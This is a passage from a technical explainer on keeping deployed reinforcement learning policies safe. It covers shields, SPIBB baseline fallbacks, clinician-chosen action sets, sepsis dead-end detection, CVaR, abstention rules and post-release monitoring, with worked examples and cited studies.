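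The discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count towards the values, may also have contributed. The original network used γ = 0.97 per market event, so a reward 100 events ahead counted for 5 per cent of its value. At the simulator's average rates, a typical one-sided spell lasts about 1,800 events. The retrained network used γ = 0.999, so a reward 100 events ahead counted for 90 per cent. Moret and Lillo changed the discount factor, the training conditions and the inputs together, so their results do not show how much each change helped. All of these results come from a simulation without trading fees, in which the other traders place orders at random and never react strategically to the market maker.

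## Limits and fallbacks for a policy in use

The 8-share limit capped the simulated market maker's exposure regardless of the values its network produced, but it did not prevent large losses. Engineers can set similar limits on any greedy policy, or give it a safer fallback for when its value estimates are unreliable. Which measure helps depends on the kind of error.

### Rules that block actions

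A shield is a program that prevents an agent from taking actions that would break a stated safety rule. Suppose a rule forbids the warehouse robot to work on a low battery. The network may still output 120 for working and 114.3 for recharging, but the robot recharges because that is the best permitted action. DQN suits shielding because its outputs already rank the actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Q-values in this way.

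*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to use a shield. The shield can remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is forbidden. The second method works even on a network that has finished training.

To be useful, a shield that blocks unsafe actions has to account for what could happen after each action. In one published example, a tank must stay below 100 litres and never run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when a valve is open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each position for at least three seconds. If the valve opened at 94 litres, another 6 could arrive before it could close, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since 3 could drain away during the three seconds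 the valve must then stay shut.

Alshiekh and colleagues computed this shield in less than a second. It can be computed without knowing the heater's energy use, which the policy has to learn, but it requires correct limits on the flows. If 3 litres a second could flow in, opening the valve at 93 litres might overfill the tank.

In tests with DQN, a simulated car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while a shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, with no loss of score. However, the shield read the oxygen level directly from the simulator, and a real system would need a reliable sensor for this. The shield also has to stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the actions it blocks.

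A shield's rules can also become outdated. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested DQN with several shields on a simulated mine pump and on Seaquest. When conditions changed after training, one of the guarantees held only if the designers had repaired the rules in advance or the shield could adapt them.

Shielding doesn't correct poor choices that the rules permit, such as a robot recharging a full battery forever. It also doesn't help where nobody can write the rule, as with most doses in sepsis treatment.

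One alternative is to learn the shield. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses networks called cost critics to estimate how much harm will follow an action. The table shows its results on a simulated task; a lower safety cost is better.

| Version | Average return | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.808 | 2.002 |
| One cost critic | 0.770 | 1.240 |
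| Two cost critics | 0.836 | 1.360 |
| Four cost critics | 0.898 | 0.920 |

The full version more than halved the safety cost and raised the return. Some harm remained, however, and using two critics instead of one slightly increased it. A learned shield can make the same kinds of error as the policy it is supposed to limit.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take a more cautious approach. They assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and they estimate the probabilities from the data. Around each estimate they put a margin of

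√( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ),

where N is the number of examples and δ the accepted chance of error. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within the margins. With δ = 0.001 and 20 examples, the margin is 0.44. An action that never did harm in those 20 cases might therefore still do harm 44 per cent of the time. To pass a limit of 20 per cent, it would need about 95 harmless examples, and to pass a limit of 1 per cent, about 38,000.

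### Falling back on the existing policy

Many learned policies replace one that already works tolerably well. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a method, SPIBB, that keeps the old policy, called the baseline, wherever the data are thin. SPIBB counts the examples of each action in each state. If an action has fewer than N examples in a state, the new policy takes it there with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N examples.

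In the earlier example, the behaviour policy chose A, B and C with probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and their estimated values were 5, 6 and 11. With 100 records, C has only two examples. If N is 10, the new policy takes C 2 per cent of the time and B 98 per cent. With a million records, C has 20,000 examples and the policy can choose it every time. Batch-constrained Q-learning would exclude C in both cases.

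A variant of SPIBB lets the probability of a rare action fall but not rise. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) explains that the original version leaves that probability unchanged even if the action's estimated value is very low, while the variant removes actions that look worse than the current policy. The variant has no proof of safety, but Laroche and colleagues found it safer in most of their tests.

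For the original version, they proved that with probability 1 − δ the new policy loses at most

[4V / (1 − γ)] × √[ (2/N) ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ) ] − estimated gain

compared with the baseline. V is the largest possible return, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. One of their test problems is a grid with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. For N = 20 and 95 per cent confidence, the first term is about 128, so the formula guarantees nothing. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes how to work backwards from an acceptable loss to the necessary N. With the formula above, reducing the first term to 0.1 would take about 33 million examples of each action in each state.

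The practical case for SPIBB therefore rests on experiments. Laroche and colleagues trained DQN on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded transitions from a simulated helicopter. The baseline was a partly trained DQN with some randomness. Across 300 runs, ordinary DQN did clearly worse than the baseline on average, while the SPIBB version did better. With N of at least 8, the SPIBB version also beat the baseline in the worst tenth of runs.

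In the helicopter experiment, SPIBB counted similar states because a helicopter is never in exactly the same state twice. Counting took about 20 minutes for 10,000 transitions, and the time grows with the square of the dataset's size. At that rate a million transitions would take more than four months, although other counting methods exist. SPIBB also improved more slowly than ordinary learning in randomly generated problems with a bad baseline and little data, where departing from the baseline carried little risk.

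SPIBB offers no protection if the baseline is dangerous. Galesloot and colleagues therefore apply their shield to the baseline as well as to the new policy. They ran four benchmarks 1,000 times each. The largest was a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. In that maze, the average of the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, whatever the size of the dataset.

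The shield helped most when data were scarce. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice, neither kind of policy then reached the goal, but the shielded policies almost always avoided the holes, while the unshielded ones also took unsafe actions. With more data, the two kinds of policy did about equally well in these tests. Galesloot and colleagues still warn that the shield can block actions with a high reward and a small risk.

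### Near-equal actions for a person to choose from

A policy can also recommend several actions and leave the choice to a person who has information the network lacks, such as a drug's side effects. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) aim for sets of actions that keep the long-run return within a chosen percentage of the optimum, whichever action the person picks each time.

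Listing every action whose value is close to the best does not ensure good results over repeated choices. For the robot with a charged battery, recharging has a value of 90 and working has a value of 100, so a margin of 15 per cent would allow both, even though an operator who chose recharging every time would earn nothing.

Tang and colleagues therefore calculate values as if the person always chose the worst action in the set. This works when a task never returns to an earlier state, but the robot's task does, and no consistent set exists for it. If the set includes recharging, the value of recharging falls to 0, which is too low to include, but once it is removed, its value goes back to 90 and it qualifies again. Tang and colleagues saw similar instability in some test problems, mostly with wide margins or a high γ.

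They applied the method to records of 20,940 sepsis patients. With a margin of 5 per cent, half of the states had more than one recommended action. One off-policy estimate of the policy's value fell from 92.2 to 89.7, and another from 91.6 to 84.3. These drops estimate how much value is lost by giving doctors a choice, but the hospital studies give reason to doubt that such estimates are reliable for sepsis.

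In some states the method rated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equal to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that the choice hardly mattered. The records may also contain too little information about either option. A doctor could recognise such a pair as suspicious, but cannot choose a good action that was left out because the network undervalued it.

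### States with no safe way out

Some mistakes leave no good action to choose. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, call a state a dead end if a bad outcome will follow whatever anyone does. They trained two Double DQNs on sepsis records with γ = 1. The first network receives a reward of −1 for a death and the second +1 for a recovery, with no other rewards. If the first network's value for a treatment, Q_D, is accurate, then −Q_D is the lowest probability of death still achievable after that treatment.

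They then limit how often a policy may choose the treatment:

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

A treatment with a Q_D of −0.8 may be chosen at most 20 per cent of the time. A greedy policy always takes the highest-valued action, so it satisfies the rule only if that action's Q_D is exactly zero. In practice, Fatemi and colleagues flag a treatment if its Q_D is below −0.25 and its value from the recovery network is below 0.75. To flag a state, they compare the median values across all treatments with the same thresholds, rather than the highest values, which are the most likely to be extrapolation errors.

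Up to 48 hours before death, the method flagged 2.7 per cent of the patients who died as being in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent. The test group contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, so the method made roughly eight correct flags and five false ones. A flag is therefore a reason to reassess the patient, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against using it to withhold treatment. Overestimation also makes the detector miss dead ends, because it raises their values too close to zero to be flagged.

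A program can check for dead ends exactly if the rules of the task are known, but no such check exists for a patient. *Critic-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Coverage Path Planning* (2026) trains a policy to visit every cell of a sea map once. When a check during training detected dead ends early, 98.1 per cent of routes succeeded, compared with 24.8 per cent without the check, when the penalty came many steps after the mistake.

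### Choosing by the worst outcomes

If a network learns a distribution of returns, a policy can choose actions by their worst outcomes instead of their average. A common measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of returns. Suppose one action always returns 40, while another returns 60 nine times in ten and −40 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 50. But with α = 0.1 its CVaR is −40, so a policy that maximizes CVaR takes the first action, which lowers the average return by 10. With α = 0.8 the second action's CVaR is 47.5, so the policy takes the second action.

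CVaR helps only with risks the network has learned about. With 20 examples of the second action, there is a 12 per cent chance that none returned −40. If none did, the action appears to return 60 every time, and the policy prefers it for every α.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) combines CVaR with the penalty from conservative Q-learning. Its dead-end detector for intensive-care patients gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average than the original detector and increased detection by 20 per cent. Some of this gain is automatic because CVaR can never exceed the average, so with the same thresholds the detector flags patients at least as early, including some it flags falsely.

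### When to abstain

An agent abstains when it takes the fallback instead of its own best action. Suppose the best action has an estimated value of 8.0 ± 1.5 and the fallback 7.0 ± 0.3. The intervals, 6.5 to 9.5 and 6.7 to 7.3, overlap, so a rule that requires separate intervals keeps the fallback. With the same margins, the best action would need an estimate above 8.8 to replace it.

If the estimates are correct, the rule gives up 1 point at each such decision. It is also strict, because the action it rejects has about a 90 per cent chance of being better if these are 95 per cent intervals and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Some strictness makes sense because of the optimizer's curse.

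The intervals often come from the spread of several networks trained on the same data, which is a serious weakness. Five networks might estimate the value of working on a low battery at 120 ± 3 and of recharging at 114 ± 1. The intervals don't overlap, so the rule allows working, even though its true value is 30. All five networks overestimated it because they extrapolated from the same examples of working on a charged battery. The spread measures how much the estimates depend on randomness in training, but it doesn't measure the error they share.

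Disagreement between networks is a useful warning that an estimate may be wrong, but agreement is only weak evidence that it is right. When Laroche and colleagues trained DQN repeatedly on one dataset of 10,000 transitions, changing only the random seed, they got very different Q-networks and policies. In the tandem experiments, the active and passive networks disagreed more about actions that the active agent did not prefer.

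A better rule would also require a minimum number of similar examples, as SPIBB does. The robot has no examples of working on a low battery, so it would recharge. The rule would still fail when the records are plentiful but omit the reasons for the doctors' choices.

### After release

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* notes that offline policies often perform well during development but fail once deployed. Monitoring can reveal such failures, though sometimes slowly.

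The most direct check is to compare the predicted returns with the returns the policy earns, using the same rewards and discount factor. If returns have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 125 episodes give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shortfall of 5 points at the 5 per cent significance level. If a hospital policy should keep mortality at 16.4 per cent, detecting a rise to 18.4 per cent with the same reliability takes about 2,700 patients. If the reward is survival after 90 days, the hospital must also wait three months for each result.

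Comparing predicted with actual returns does not show whether the reward omits something important, so someone should also track outcomes that the reward leaves out. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) found that policies trained only to reduce pain chose actions associated with higher mortality up to 30 days after discharge. Such a policy could reduce pain exactly as predicted, so the comparison would not reveal the problem. Policies trained to value both pain relief and survival were associated with lower mortality.

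Before the final outcomes are known, the engineer can count the decisions for which the records contain few similar examples and compare the rate with that on held-out records. If it rises from 2 to 6 per cent in the first week, the policy is reaching unfamiliar states or the environment has changed. The count misses changes that do not appear in the inputs. It also depends on a good measure of similarity, since a small change on the screen ruined DQN's play in Pong.

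Widening use in stages limits the damage a bad policy can do while evidence about it accumulates. At first the policy can make recommendations without acting on them, which shows how often it would choose actions outside the data but not what those actions would lead to. It can then control a few cases, preferably chosen at random so that the comparison with the old policy is fair. Loon did something similar when it flew one balloon with the learned controller near another with the old one. Laroche and colleagues point out that many systems run on large numbers of devices that are slow to update, and that in farming or medicine the results may take years. In such cases a bad policy can do a lot of harm before anyone withdraws it, so the early stages should be smaller and longer.

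A short trial is weak evidence about rare disasters. A policy that causes a disaster in 1 per cent of episodes has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 episodes without one, so 300 safe episodes do not rule out that rate. Small risks also add up in a system that runs without being reset. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) describes how such an agent eventually gets trapped if it cannot completely avoid irreversible hazards. An agent with a 0.1 per cent risk of getting trapped at each decision has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 decisions.

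These checks apply to one set of weights, so the engineer should freeze the network during the trial. If it continues to learn, policy churn means the earlier results no longer apply to the policy in use, and a long safe period can make the network forget rare disasters.

Limiting the size of each update might reduce these problems. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) proved that, under its assumptions, a policy improves steadily if each new version stays close enough to the current one. The paper's algorithm matched or outperformed PPO on 57 Atari games. But the algorithm is on-policy, so the proof does not cover DQN. Atari scores are also weak evidence of safety elsewhere.

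A frozen network can become outdated, so it will need retraining at some point. It is safer to retrain a separate copy and put it through the same tests and stages as the original, although the policy in use will keep making its known mistakes for longer. New data collected with a greedy policy cover only the actions it selects, leaving the alternatives untested. Choosing at random between a few well-tested actions of nearly equal value would keep the data more varied and reduce the return only slightly.
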